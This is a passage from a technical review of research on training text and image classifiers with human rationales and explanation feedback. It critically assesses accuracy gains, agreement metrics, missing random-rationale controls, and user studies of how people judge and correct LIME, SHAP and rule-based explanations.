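In early work by Zaidan and colleagues, real human highlights raised accuracy on film reviews by almost four points. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, used the same reviews to train two small neural networks that weight the sentences of a review before classifying it. One network learned the weights from the labels alone, and the other learned to favour sentences that people had highlighted. On 200 test reviews, the first scored 88.5% and the second 90.0%, a difference of three reviews. Each score was the best of several trials.

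Training on highlights had a clearer effect on the explanations. For 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly, paid judges compared the three sentences with the most weight in each network. They preferred the sentences from the network trained on highlights for 43% of the reviews and those from the other network for 20%, and rated the rest as equal.

The gap between the two outcomes was even wider in later experiments with larger text models. In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) trained a classifier together with an extractor, a second model that scores each word's importance. Extra terms in the loss rewarded the extractor for choosing words that people had highlighted and words that the classifier relied on. They trained on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

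| | Without the extra terms | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 against human highlights | 0.254 | 0.792 |
| Accuracy on e-SNLI | 90.47% | 90.33% |
| Accuracy on MNLI, pairs from more varied texts | 74.65% | 74.10% |
| Accuracy on HANS, pairs written to mislead | 67.09% | 66.06% |

Agreement with human reasons tripled, but accuracy fell slightly on all three datasets. Accuracy fell by a point on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that models get wrong if they assume one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. This result weakens one possible defence, that the model had to give up a shortcut that still works on similar data. If that explained the drop, accuracy should have risen on HANS, where the shortcut fails.

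The abstract of *REFER* claims better accuracy on both similar and shifted data, but this comparison doesn't show that the extra terms improved it. Accuracy rose on only one of the paper's test sets, from 76% to 78% on 50 MNLI pairs that the researchers annotated themselves. That is a difference of one correct answer.

High agreement also does not show that a particular prediction is right. When the classifier was wrong, the extractor's words still had a token F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.80 when it was right. The extractor had apparently learned which words people tend to highlight, whether or not the classifier made the right prediction from them.

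### Why copying the highlights can be the wrong objective

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) investigates why training on highlights so often fails to raise accuracy. It follows up a 2020 study by Carton, Rathore and Tan of how informative human rationales are for a model. Carton, Kanoria and Tan took a BERT model trained on full texts and showed it only the words that people had highlighted. On MultiRC, where the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true, accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. So the model could make better use of the information in the highlights.

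This average combines two opposite effects. BERT got 26% of the cases wrong when it saw only the highlights, but it got 27% of those cases right from the full text. Showing only the highlights therefore changed about 7% of all answers from right to wrong. Since accuracy still rose by about six points, it must also have corrected about 13% of all answers.

Carton and colleagues then damaged the highlights to see how accurate they need to be. The advantage over the full text disappeared once about 40% of the highlighted tokens were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm. For this model, then, including the important words matters more than excluding the unimportant ones.

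The usual training method ignores this difference. It trains an extractor to mark the tokens that people marked, and a predictor to classify the text with all other tokens hidden. The loss is

L = ℓ(y, ŷ) + (λ/n) Σ ℓ(αᵢ, α̂ᵢ)

where y is the correct label, ŷ is the prediction, n is the number of tokens, and ℓ is the cross-entropy. The value αᵢ is 1 if a person marked token i and 0 otherwise, α̂ᵢ is the extractor's value for that token, and λ sets how much the highlights count.

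People marked about 52 of the 336 tokens in a typical MultiRC text, so an extractor that marked nothing would agree with them on 85% of the tokens. Carton and colleagues multiplied the loss on human-marked tokens by up to 5. At a weight of 5, the 52 marked tokens count as much as 260 unmarked ones, close to the 284 in the text.

They also tried two other changes. One made the extractor mark whole sentences. The other tagged every token as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unmarked ones, so the predictor could still read the full text. The table gives accuracy, with token F1 against human highlights in brackets. FEVER is a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia passages.

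| Training | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Extractor, no human highlights | 67.2% (0.22) | 88.3% (0.23) | 88.9% (0.41) |
| Extractor, usual training on highlights | 67.0% (0.47) | 90.7% (0.68) | 87.8% (0.59) |
| Best modified version | 71.2% (0.57) | 91.5% (0.81) | 90.1% (0.60) |

On MultiRC, the usual training doubled agreement but left accuracy below plain BERT's. Its extractor found 53% of the tokens that people had marked, less than the 60% or so that the damage test suggests it needs. The best modified version found 78%, although people had marked fewer than half of the tokens it selected. On e-SNLI, the usual training raised agreement but lowered accuracy, and the best version's 0.4-point lead over BERT was not statistically significant.

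The three-point gain on MultiRC comes from the best of 72 versions, so it probably overstates the benefit somewhat. The gain is unlikely to be pure luck, though, since marking whole sentences raised accuracy by about 1.5 points across all the versions, and tagging tokens raised it by about 1.2.

More seriously, tagging leaves the whole text visible, so the predictor need not use the marked words, as Carton and colleagues acknowledge. The most accurate version therefore gives less assurance that the model relies on human reasons than the strict version, which did not improve accuracy on MultiRC.

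They also tried training the extractor only on highlights from which the predictor got the right answer, to avoid learning from unhelpful ones. This made no real difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. Agreement fell even on the examples with helpful highlights, possibly because the extractor had fewer examples to learn from.

### Trading accuracy for agreement

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, treat the balance between accuracy and agreement as a choice for whoever trains the model. Their loss is

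L = w₁ · (loss on the labels) + w₂ · (loss on the rationales), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The second part trains the model on only the words that people highlighted in each text. It rewards the model for giving the correct class a higher score on those words than on words picked at random from the same text. LIME and SHAP serve only to measure agreement after training, which avoids the circularity of explanation penalties.

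The researchers trained 30 versions with different weights for each combination of model and data. In the main example, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, separated hateful from normal posts in HateXplain. Trained on labels alone, it was 84.8% accurate. The version with the highest agreement was 0.8 points less accurate, but its AUPRC was 1.1 points higher. Many of the original explanations already matched the highlights perfectly, and excluding those, the gain in AUPRC was 3.3 points.

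The terms of the exchange differed widely between models and datasets, as these changes in percentage points show:

| Model and data | Accuracy | AUPRC with LIME | AUPRC with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, HateXplain | −0.73 | +2.51 | +8.79 |
| Word-frequency model, HateXplain | −9.35 | +6.96 | +5.98 |
| DistilBERT, sentiment of tweets | +0.09 | +1.32 | +4.79 |
| BERT-Mini, film reviews | +0.28 | +0.39 | +0.76 |

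In each row, LIME and SHAP explain the same trained model. For BERT-large, the gain in agreement is more than three times as large with SHAP as with LIME, so the performance lost per point of agreement gained depends on the explainer. Resck and colleagues also chose these versions from plots of the test results, which tends to make the trade-off look better than it would on new data.

They argue that a trade-off must exist because, with a fixed architecture, bringing a model closer to the rationales moves it away from its optimum. That is true of the loss on the training data, since adding a second goal can't improve on the lowest possible value of the first. But it doesn't follow for new data, where a model that fits its training labels a little less closely may make fewer mistakes. Accuracy did rise slightly in the last two rows.

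*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers. The researchers tried to stop a network that labels people in photographs as male or female from relying on the background. Instead of human feedback, they used outlines of the people from an existing dataset. They tested CAIPI's counterexamples, Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty, and a combination of the two. They measured agreement as the overlap between the outline and the image regions the network relied on, using a score equivalent to F1.

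| Training | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.316 | 74.58% |
| CAIPI, most accurate version | 0.343 | 75.42% |
| CAIPI, version with the most overlap | 0.502 | 66.10% |
| Gradient penalty, best version | 0.356 | 72.35% |
| Combination, best version | 0.463 | 74.85% |

The largest rise in overlap came with a drop of more than eight points in accuracy. The largest gain in accuracy was 0.84 points, or about two of the 257 test images. The combination looks better because it raised overlap by almost half without reducing accuracy, but it is also the best of 12 versions.

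Higher overlap didn't go with greater fairness either. Satriani and colleagues wanted the errors to fall evenly on men and women, and the most even split, 51.3% to 48.7%, came from the version with the lowest overlap, 0.229. The person's outline is also a poor stand-in for the right reason here because it includes clothing. A network that decided by whether the person wore a skirt would score well on overlap while relying on a stereotype.

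### Accuracy on shifted data

Training on human reasons should help most when the data change, if those reasons apply across more datasets than accidental patterns do. Resck and colleagues tested their DistilBERT model on HatEval, a separate collection of hateful tweets about immigrants and women. The version that had lost 0.8 points on HateXplain gained 0.47 on HatEval. Another version gained 1.32 points on HatEval but lost 3.64 on HateXplain. Both results are consistent with the model having stopped relying on patterns specific to HateXplain, although the gains are small and come from a single pair of datasets.

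Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (November 2025) made a broader comparison in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. They fine-tuned four text models, each with 110 to 160 million parameters, on 14 versions of six datasets. They used attention regularisation, which adds a penalty when the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly it draws on each token, differ from the human marks. They divided each model's F1 score for predicting the label by the score of the same model trained without marks, so a ratio above 1 means the marks helped.

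The average ratio exceeded 1 in 6 to 8 of the 14 versions, depending on the model. When the researchers resampled the three runs behind each average, many of those gains were too small or too variable to count as consistent. Ten of the 56 combinations of model and data showed a consistent gain, five of them for BERT, and in six others the marks made the model consistently worse. Kamp and colleagues point out that three runs are very few for estimating intervals by resampling.

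The most striking result was in detecting whether a sentence argues for or against something, such as a minimum wage. On topics absent from the training data, the marks raised BERT's score by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79. On familiar topics, they raised it by only 1%, from 0.81 to 0.82. The marks thus removed most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar topics, as one would hope if BERT had been relying on topic words. But the other three models did no better on unfamiliar topics with the marks, and their average scores fell by 3% to 7%.

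The largest gain in the comparison was 22%, for a newer model called ModernBERT on hate speech. Its score rose from only 0.50 to about 0.61, still below the 0.66 that ordinary BERT achieved without any marks. The researchers mostly used default settings, and a better-tuned ModernBERT might have had less to gain.

Only part of this comparison uses reasons that people gave for a label. Eight of the 14 versions come from grammar and name-tagging data, where the marked words are the phrase or name that the model has to detect. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI do have human highlights, and the ratio for them was between 0.98 and 1.00 for all four models.

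### Fewer labels

Highlighting the relevant part of each example could reduce the number of labels needed, because one highlighted example can rule out many patterns that would otherwise require more examples. Tao and Shokri tested this on photographs of two blue birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, which differ mainly in the size of their beaks. A small square marked the beak in each training image. With 60 images, a small network scored 68.4% when it learned from labels alone, 74.9% with the gradient penalty and 86.0% with Tao and Shokri's two-step method.

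Networks trained with the squares were also more similar to each other. Two networks trained with the two-step method gave the same answer for 87% of the test birds, compared with 58% for two trained on labels alone. This suggests that the squares narrowed the range of rules the networks learned.

The researchers repeated the bird test after adding a red square to every training image of one species and a green square to every image of the other. On clean test images, the two-step method scored 87.8% and labels alone scored 69.8%. This is weak evidence of resistance to shortcuts, because the squares didn't lower the accuracy of labels alone. The drawings of foxes and cats were a better test. With 500 drawings, a planted square lowered the two-step method's accuracy from 87.4% to 69.8%. That was still higher than the 61.1% for labels alone, but the network used the square even though it had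 learned the right reason.

Whether the saving in labels is worth its cost depends on the size of the dataset. Tao and Shokri put the price of a label at 1.2 cents and that of a marked region at 3.6 cents, so an image with both costs as much as four labels. These are their results for foxes and cats, with the costs worked out from those prices:

| With marked regions | Cost | Labels only | Cost |
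|---|---|---|---|
| 50 images, 75.0% | $2.40 | 500 images, 75.4% | $6.00 |
| 300 images, 84.8% | $14.40 | 1,000 images, 83.7% | $12.00 |
| 500 images, 87.4% | $24.00 | 1,500 images, 88.1% | $18.00 |

Marking regions is cheaper for the smallest dataset and more expensive for the other two. Tao and Shokri conclude that explanations can be more cost-effective than more labels, and report that their method needs between a third and a tenth as many images. At these prices, however, it saves money only if it needs fewer than a quarter as many. The comparison changes if more images are unavailable, as with a rare disease.

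Such large savings may also depend on the setting, since the networks had two or three convolutional layers and the marks followed a rule that the researchers already knew to be correct. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, which built on a large pretrained network, advice no longer helped once each classifier started with ten images.

### What a random-rationale control would show

A model can improve after training on human rationales for reasons other than the human knowledge in them. An additional loss term can make a model fit its training labels less tightly, and this alone sometimes improves accuracy on new data. The method may also add a layer or give the researcher more settings to choose from.

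A random-rationale control helps to tell these explanations apart. Researchers train the same model in the same way but move each example's marks to random words, keeping the number of marks the same. The gain depends on which words people chose if only the human marks raise accuracy, but not if random marks raise it as much.

A comparison between human highlights and random marks needs to keep the number of marks in each post the same, because that number can reveal the label. Normal posts in HateXplain have no highlights, so an extra loss on the highlighted words applies only to the other posts and could make the model favour those classes. Random marks in the same posts would have the same effect, so any remaining difference in results would come from which words were marked. A further test could give every class the same number of marks to see how much of the benefit came from the imbalance.

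Whether closer agreement with human reasons improves learning can depend on the method. When Friedrich and colleagues used arbitrary masks, one penalty kept nearly all of its benefit, while the input gradient penalty lost most of its own.

Several studies of text use random words, but for other purposes. Carton and colleagues damaged the highlights only when testing an already trained model. This shows how much the model depends on the quality of the highlights, but not whether random highlights would have trained it equally well. Resck and colleagues use random words within the loss, as examples of bad rationales. Strout and colleagues asked judges to compare a network's chosen sentences with random ones, which tests the explanations rather than the training. Tao and Shokri compare their method with training on labels alone and with the gradient penalty, but not with a version of their method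 that uses randomly placed squares. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gain on the birds came from the beaks and how much from the additional layer and training step.

A control would also help interpret one of Kamp and colleagues' findings. Several people annotated each hate speech post, and three of the four models gained more when the marks included every word that anyone chose rather than only the words everyone chose. Kamp and colleagues take this as evidence that the disputed words are informative. But the extra marks also make the penalty less restrictive, which might help regardless of which words are added. Adding the same number of random words to the unanimous ones would distinguish these explanations.

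### When gains appear

Gains are easiest to explain when a team knows what the shortcut is. The feedback then removes a specific fault, and the team can check whether it worked using a test set without the shortcut. With ordinary benchmarks, the team may be correcting a fault that the model doesn't have. Carton and colleagues say that earlier approaches have generally failed to improve accuracy significantly, citing a review by Hase and Bansal. This is consistent with the large gains on planted shortcuts, because such feedback can help only a little when the model has no harmful shortcut.

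Small datasets also leave more room for improvement. The best versions in Carton and colleagues' experiments gained 3.1 points on MultiRC (about 32,000 examples), 1.3 on FEVER (76,000), and 0.4 on e-SNLI (569,000). The datasets differ in other ways too, so size may not be the reason.

One of those differences is how well a model can predict the label from the highlights alone. When BERT, trained on full texts, was given only the highlights, its score rose by about 6 points on MultiRC and fell by about 1 on FEVER and about 16 on e-SNLI. The gains from training rank the three datasets in the same order. A model plausibly learns little from highlights that leave out something it needs, but three datasets are too few to establish the pattern.

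Kamp and colleagues looked for the same pattern across six datasets and didn't find it. They measured sufficiency as the drop in the model's probability for the correct label when the model is given only the marked words, so a value near zero means those words are enough. For BERT, training on the marks tended to help more where this value was low, with a correlation of −0.49, but the result could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The other models showed little or no relationship.

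Within single datasets, the researchers were surprised to find that the model often predicted better on texts with high values, meaning texts whose marked words were not enough. This follows partly from the definition. With two classes, the probability can drop by more than 0.5 only if it was above 0.5 for the full text, so the model must have classified the full text correctly. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether rationales are useful for training.

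Sufficiency may also predict so little because it measures how well a model trained on labels can already predict the label from the marked words. If the model can do this and already relies on those words in the full text, it learns nothing new from the marks. The most useful rationale would contain enough information to predict the label but mark words that the model relies on too little, and a sufficiency score measures only part of this.

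The model also has to be able to represent the intended rule, because pointing it to the right words doesn't help if it can't draw the inference from them. In one FEVER example, the claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros., but the passage says that the company has belonged to the Wanda Group since 2016. The human highlights left out this detail. Carton and colleagues' best model marked it but still predicted that the passage supported the claim.

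The same limitation may explain why the word-frequency model in Resck and colleagues' study lost so much accuracy as its agreement with human reasons increased. It represents a post by how often each word occurs, regardless of order, so it can't learn that a word is hateful in one phrase and harmless in another. Any extra weight it gives to words that people highlighted in hateful posts applies wherever those words appear. DistilBERT can use context, and the version that agreed most with human reasons lost less than a point of accuracy.

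### Large language models

Every text model with a reported size in these experiments is small by current standards. BERT-large, the largest that Resck and colleagues tested, has about 330 million parameters. A large language model has learned from far more text and may already connect the right words to a label, in which case human highlights would add less. It can also follow a written instruction to ignore a feature, which BERT can't. Experiments on BERT don't show whether either difference makes training on rationales unnecessary.

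Kamp and colleagues report that Krishna and colleagues (2023) and Bhan and colleagues (2024) found that adding explanations to the prompt can improve the answers of larger models, such as Mistral-7B (about 7 billion parameters). But attribution methods produced those explanations, not people, so the gains don't come from closer agreement with human reasons.

Tao and Shokri propose, as future work, extending their two-step method to large language models. A person would mark the important words in a prompt, and training would adjust a small layer added to each attention block, leaving most of the model unchanged. A convincing test would compare human marks with random ones and measure accuracy on shifted data, since higher agreement alone could mean only that the model had learned which words people tend to highlight.

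## How well people judge and correct explanations

A simulated user flags every irrelevant feature in an explanation and no relevant ones. A real person has to read the explanation, compare it with what she knows and decide whether a feature's importance score is justified. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately. No model in the studies below learned from people's corrections to its LIME or SHAP explanations.

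### Spotting a wrong reason

Besides running simulations, Teso and Kersting gave 17 undergraduates on an introductory deep-learning course a questionnaire that showed a model learning to classify black-and-white images of three by three pixels. The students knew the correct rule, that an image is positive if its two top corners are white. They watched three five-round training sessions, which all had the same images, predictions and labels. In each session, the model was wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

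The first session had no explanations. In the second, each explanation highlighted two pixels, which were the two top corners from the fourth round onwards. In the third, the explanations never consistently highlighted the corners. The students answered three questions after each session, and the table shows the share who said yes.

| Question | No explanations | Explanations reach the right rule | Explanations do not |
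|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to test it on ten more images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

The explanations changed the students' opinions of both the model's rule and its accuracy, although its predictions were identical in all three sessions. This is reasonable because a model that relies on the wrong pixels will probably fail on other images. Teso and Kersting interpret the students' low interest in further tests after the third session as a sign that they were already sure the model was wrong.

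This was an easy test of judgement, because the students knew the rule and only had to check whether two highlighted pixels were the corners. They watched a fictional annotator supply the labels in each session and didn't correct anything themselves.

People did much worse when they had to find a fault themselves. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) asked 14 computer science students and 7 professionals to check a model of Californian house prices with LIME and with SHAP. Weber had planted two faults in one version of the data. One replaced the income figures in a quarter of the districts where homes were expensive. The other swapped the names of two features, longitude and the number of households. After the swap, the explanations showed the number of households as very important and longitude as unimportant, even though latitude still mattered a lot.

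Only two participants found one of the faults with SHAP, and one found a fault with LIME. Yet participants generally reported that they understood the model, had confidence in it and found the explanations plausible. If this is typical, many wrong explanations will go uncorrected because they look reasonable.

The result may not carry over fully to explanatory interactive learning, where an annotator looks at one prediction at a time, only has to judge the listed features, and is supposed to know the subject. Weber's participants had to search for anything odd in a model and its data. In another of Weber's surveys, with 17 participants, half of the experienced developers saw at least some benefit from LIME and SHAP for finding faults, while the less experienced developers were unsure or sceptical. Weber suggests that experienced people may use these tools mainly to confirm suspicions they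 already have.

### Explanations that sway the annotator

An explanation can also change the label a person gives. The annotator in the *Active Learning++* experiment was a program. For *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 36 people in the analysis judged whether individuals in census data earned more than $80,000. They first did 20 practice cases with the answers revealed, and could consult income statistics throughout.

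The study had three groups of 12 people. One group only gave labels. Another saw the model's prediction and accepted or rejected it. The third also saw a bar chart of the five features that contributed most to the prediction. The model was a logistic regression, so the bars came directly from its coefficients, with none of the sampling noise of LIME or KernelSHAP. Everyone labelled 20 cases for an early model that started from two examples, and 20 for a late model that had received 200 correct labels. The system chose the cases by uncertainty sampling and retrained the model after every answer.

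| | Labels only | Prediction shown | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in model accuracy, early | 13.7 points | 11.7 points | 11.8 points |
| Gain in model accuracy, late | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | −0.2 points |
| Correct labels, early | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Correct labels, late | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Agreement with the model, early | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Agreement with the model, late | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |

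The explanations made no significant difference to how much the model learned. People who had done well in the practice round labelled more accurately if they saw explanations than if they saw only predictions, while those who had done badly labelled less accurately with explanations and accepted more wrong predictions. Ghai and colleagues call this an anchoring effect, meaning that a person's judgement shifts towards the model's answer. Each group had 12 people, so the pattern needs confirmation in a larger study.

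Anchoring could do more damage in CAIPI than in ordinary active learning, because every counterexample has the label the annotator accepted. Suppose an annotator wrongly accepts a prediction and marks two features as irrelevant. With three counterexamples per feature, the system adds seven training examples with the wrong label, including the original, instead of one.

The share of correct labels is also far below the 100% that simulations usually assume. Uncertainty sampling picks hard cases, and they get harder as the model improves. For the late model, people were right little more than half the time. Even one of the researchers, who knew the data well, matched the recorded incomes in only 75% of cases.

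Explanations helped people tell a poor model from a better one. When people saw explanations, their trust rose from 2.42 on a five-point scale for the early model to 2.99 for the late one, which was much more accurate. When they saw only predictions, their trust fell from 3.83 to 2.71. Trust that better reflects a model's accuracy could help an annotator decide when to stop training.

The annotators' average workload was about 3.1 out of 5 with explanations and 2.2 with labels only, but the increase was significant only for people who knew something about AI, perhaps because they examined the charts more carefully. Explanations also made the task less satisfying for people who said they don't enjoy effortful thinking.

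### What people want to say about an explanation

The group that saw explanations could also comment on them in their own words. Ghai and colleagues collected 258 comments on 480 cases, and about 45% of these were too vague to use, for example because they merely agreed with the model. The remaining 142 comments fell into these groups:

| What the comment asked for or addressed | Number |
|---|---|
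| Giving a feature more or less weight | 81 |
| Removing or adding a feature, or reversing its effect | 28 |
| Ranking features against each other | 12 |
| Considering features in combination | 10 |
| The model's way of reaching a decision | 6 |
| Changes in the explanation from one case to the next | 5 |

CAIPI could have used at most 28 of the 142 comments, or a fifth, because it accepts only the statement that a feature is irrelevant. Most people wanted to say that a feature mattered too much or too little. The method by Michiels and colleagues can use such feedback, but only as a number, and people tended to give just a direction, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Some comments would be hard to use with either method, such as one that working hours matter less in farming and fishing.

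The comments were also less complete than simulated corrections, because people typically mentioned only one feature. Such gaps can matter a lot, as Friedrich and colleagues found when they tested counterexamples with incomplete masks. Only one participant asked for a feature that the chart didn't show, so people may seldom supply the missing reasons that SemanticPush was designed to use.

Still, the explanations led to more varied feedback. People who saw only predictions mostly commented on the person's occupation, which wasn't always the most important feature for the model. Those who saw the chart also noticed the weight the model gave to marriage, age, race or gender.

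CAIPI relies on people to accept a prediction and then criticise the reason for it. Ghai and colleagues suggest that people may be less inclined to do this than to reject a prediction but approve of its explanation. Participants rated each explanation, and their ratings were higher overall when the prediction was correct. But among the predictions they had accepted, their ratings did not distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. The study did not train the model on the ratings or comments, so it doesn't show how useful they would have been.

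### Corrections under time pressure

The order in which a person sees good and bad explanations might also affect her corrections. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, describe two earlier studies with conflicting results. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while people who saw it fail early underestimated it. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) found no effect of order on trust. Neither study settles the question for explanatory interactive learning, because Nourani and colleagues' participants chose which items to inspect and couldn't correct the system, and Honeycutt and colleagues asked for people's opinions but didn't measure the quality of their feedback.

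Pesenti and colleagues tested 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with one face and a box that supposedly showed where a model had found it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. There was no model, and the researchers had placed the boxes. They measured accuracy as the share of the true face area that the participant's box covered.

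In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images, of which 60% had a correct box. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. Average accuracy was 0.75 or 0.76 in every group. Order had a clear effect only when the image was hard and the box was wrong. In those cases, overlap with the model's box was lower among people who had seen most of the errors early (0.19) than in the other two groups (0.24).

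In the second experiment, 354 people saw two sessions of 40 images and were told that the model had been updated in between. The share of correct boxes in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, and the second session was identical for everyone. Accuracy in the second session was 0.78 in all three groups. On wrong boxes it ranged from 0.68 to 0.70, and the order had no effect on agreement with the model. Ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness did not differ between groups in either experiment.

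Pesenti and colleagues conclude that people gave generally satisfactory feedback and that order effects are not a serious problem. The sample is large enough to make the second conclusion convincing for this task. The quality of the feedback was more mixed, with accuracy in the first experiment at 0.88 on easy images and 0.62 on hard ones. On hard images with a correct box, accuracy was only 0.67. Confirming such a box would have scored 1, so people must have moved some boxes that were already correct.

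Dragging a box onto a face is a better-defined task than judging the output of LIME or SHAP. Everyone knows what a face looks like, and each image in the experiments had exactly one right answer. A person who sees that SHAP gives age an attribution of 0.3 has no such answer to compare it with, and the right number depends on the background input. The experiments show that people can point to the right part of an image fairly reliably, but they don't test whether people can judge attributions.

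### Trust in a model one has to correct

Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) also reported that people trusted a system less, and thought it less accurate, after correcting its mistakes. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) extended that study with new groups and two new experiments.

The first experiment had 107 participants and reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups. Participants reviewed 90 images from a supposed face detector whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Some only said whether each result was correct, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew new ones. In both cases, some people were told that the system learned from their answers, although it never did.

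According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when the task had an objectively right answer. In the experiment's own tests, however, neither trust nor estimated accuracy differed significantly between people who drew boxes and people who didn't, though those who drew boxes judged the system's change over time more negatively. Being told that the system was learning made no significant difference. Estimates of accuracy fell between the first and third rounds across the groups, although actual accuracy stayed the same.

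The other two experiments came closer to correcting a LIME explanation. A simple text classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most to its prediction. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the predictions and rated the words, and a third also edited the list of words. One experiment had 144 online workers and the other had 94 university students. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust, estimated accuracy or the perceived relevance of the words. This time, people in all groups thought the system became more accurate, although its accuracy stayed at about 80%.

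Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how subjective the feedback is. Drawing a missing box fixes an obvious mistake, while choosing the most relevant words can feel like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. But the group that gave no feedback also thought the text classifier was improving, so teaching can't explain the whole change. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly.

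They had also altered the text classifier so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted towards history. This could have shown whether people remove wrong reasons from a list of words, but the study measured what participants thought of the system and did not feed any edits back into the classifier.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, which included credit applications, maternal health records and real financial transactions. Reviewers saw the model's score and decided whether each case was a risk. In most cases, they also saw a bar chart of Shapley values and a short text based on those values. The charts used eight versions of Shapley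 values, which differ in how they treat absent features.

None of the eight explanation versions reliably improved accuracy over showing no explanation. Three substantially raised confidence, with odds ratios between 1.49 and 1.58. If a reviewer would otherwise report strong confidence half the time, an odds ratio of 1.58 raises that to 61%. The estimates for the other five were smaller, so the abstract's claim that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is somewhat too strong. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

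The study's evidence on accuracy is less conclusive than its size suggests because it divides the reviews among eight versions. The version with the best accuracy estimate had an odds ratio of 1.19, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers are right 80% of the time without an explanation, this interval means they would be right between about 76% and 87% of the time with one.

People found the explanations more confusing than average when absent features were replaced with zero, and clearer when each absent feature was drawn at random from the data. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, so a short list may not always be easier to use. Participants in this study could not correct the explanations, but a reviewer who has become more confident in her decision may have less reason to look for a fault.

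### Editing rules instead of attributions

Some of the difficulty may come from asking people to correct numbers. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a system that lets people edit rules instead. It approximates a neural network with a decision tree, a series of questions such as whether a house is larger than a certain size. A person can rewrite the tree, and the system converts the edited version into an equivalent neural network. Training can then adjust the cut-off values or, if the person wants more help, rearrange the questions. The system shows the result as a tree again.

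Chen and colleagues compared CoExplain with a read-only tree and one that people could edit without help. Among 43 participants, both editable versions led to better understanding of the model and closer agreement between the model and the person than the read-only tree did. Editing with CoExplain took fewer edits and less time than editing without help.

A preliminary study with 14 students suggests why help is useful. The students wrote rules to predict income, house prices and heart disease, with a more accurate rule available as a guide. Most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, even if those rules were less accurate. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." They often didn't know where to set a cut-off, such as what counts as high blood pressure, and repeated editing brought limited gains. Similarly, in the comments that Ghai and colleagues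 collected, people knew the direction of a change but not its size.

The results don't transfer directly to LIME or SHAP. Editing one rule can change the model's behaviour on many inputs, while a correction to a local explanation starts from one prediction. Decision trees also suit data with a few readable features better than images or long texts.

### The time a correction takes

Asking a person to correct explanations is worthwhile only if it helps more than the labels they could have given in the same time. That time includes reading explanations that need no correction. Suppose a label takes 10 seconds, reading an explanation takes 5, and correcting one takes 15 but is needed in only 40% of cases. The average turn then takes 10 + 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 21 seconds, slightly longer than giving two labels. As the model improves, fewer explanations need correction, but the person still has to read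 them all.

None of the studies in this section timed both corrections and labels. Pesenti and colleagues' six-second limit shows that people can move a box quickly, but nobody in their experiments gave labels for comparison. Ghai and colleagues required at least 10 seconds per case and did not report times by group. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants took about 11 minutes for 90 images, and the online workers took about 19 minutes for 45 texts. That is about 7 seconds per image and 25 per text, including instructions and questionnaires, but these averages combine people who edited explanations with people who didn't. The time CoExplain saved was measured against editing rules by hand, not against labelling.

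Teso and Kersting cite a 2006 study by Raghavan, Madani and Jones as evidence that feedback on features can be even easier to give than labels. Highlighting a film review roughly doubled the time needed for some of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators. At that rate, the model has to learn as much from one highlighted review as from two labelled ones to make up for the extra time. But those annotators marked plain text and didn't have to judge an explanation first. An explanation might save time by pointing to the relevant words, or add time because the person has to work out what the numbers mean.

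The half-hour experiment by Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison, because both groups had the same amount of time. Editing explanations produced better classifiers than labelling alone, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers rebuilt the classifiers with every word as a feature. The value of a correction therefore depended on how well the model could use the extra labels, as well as on how long the correction took.
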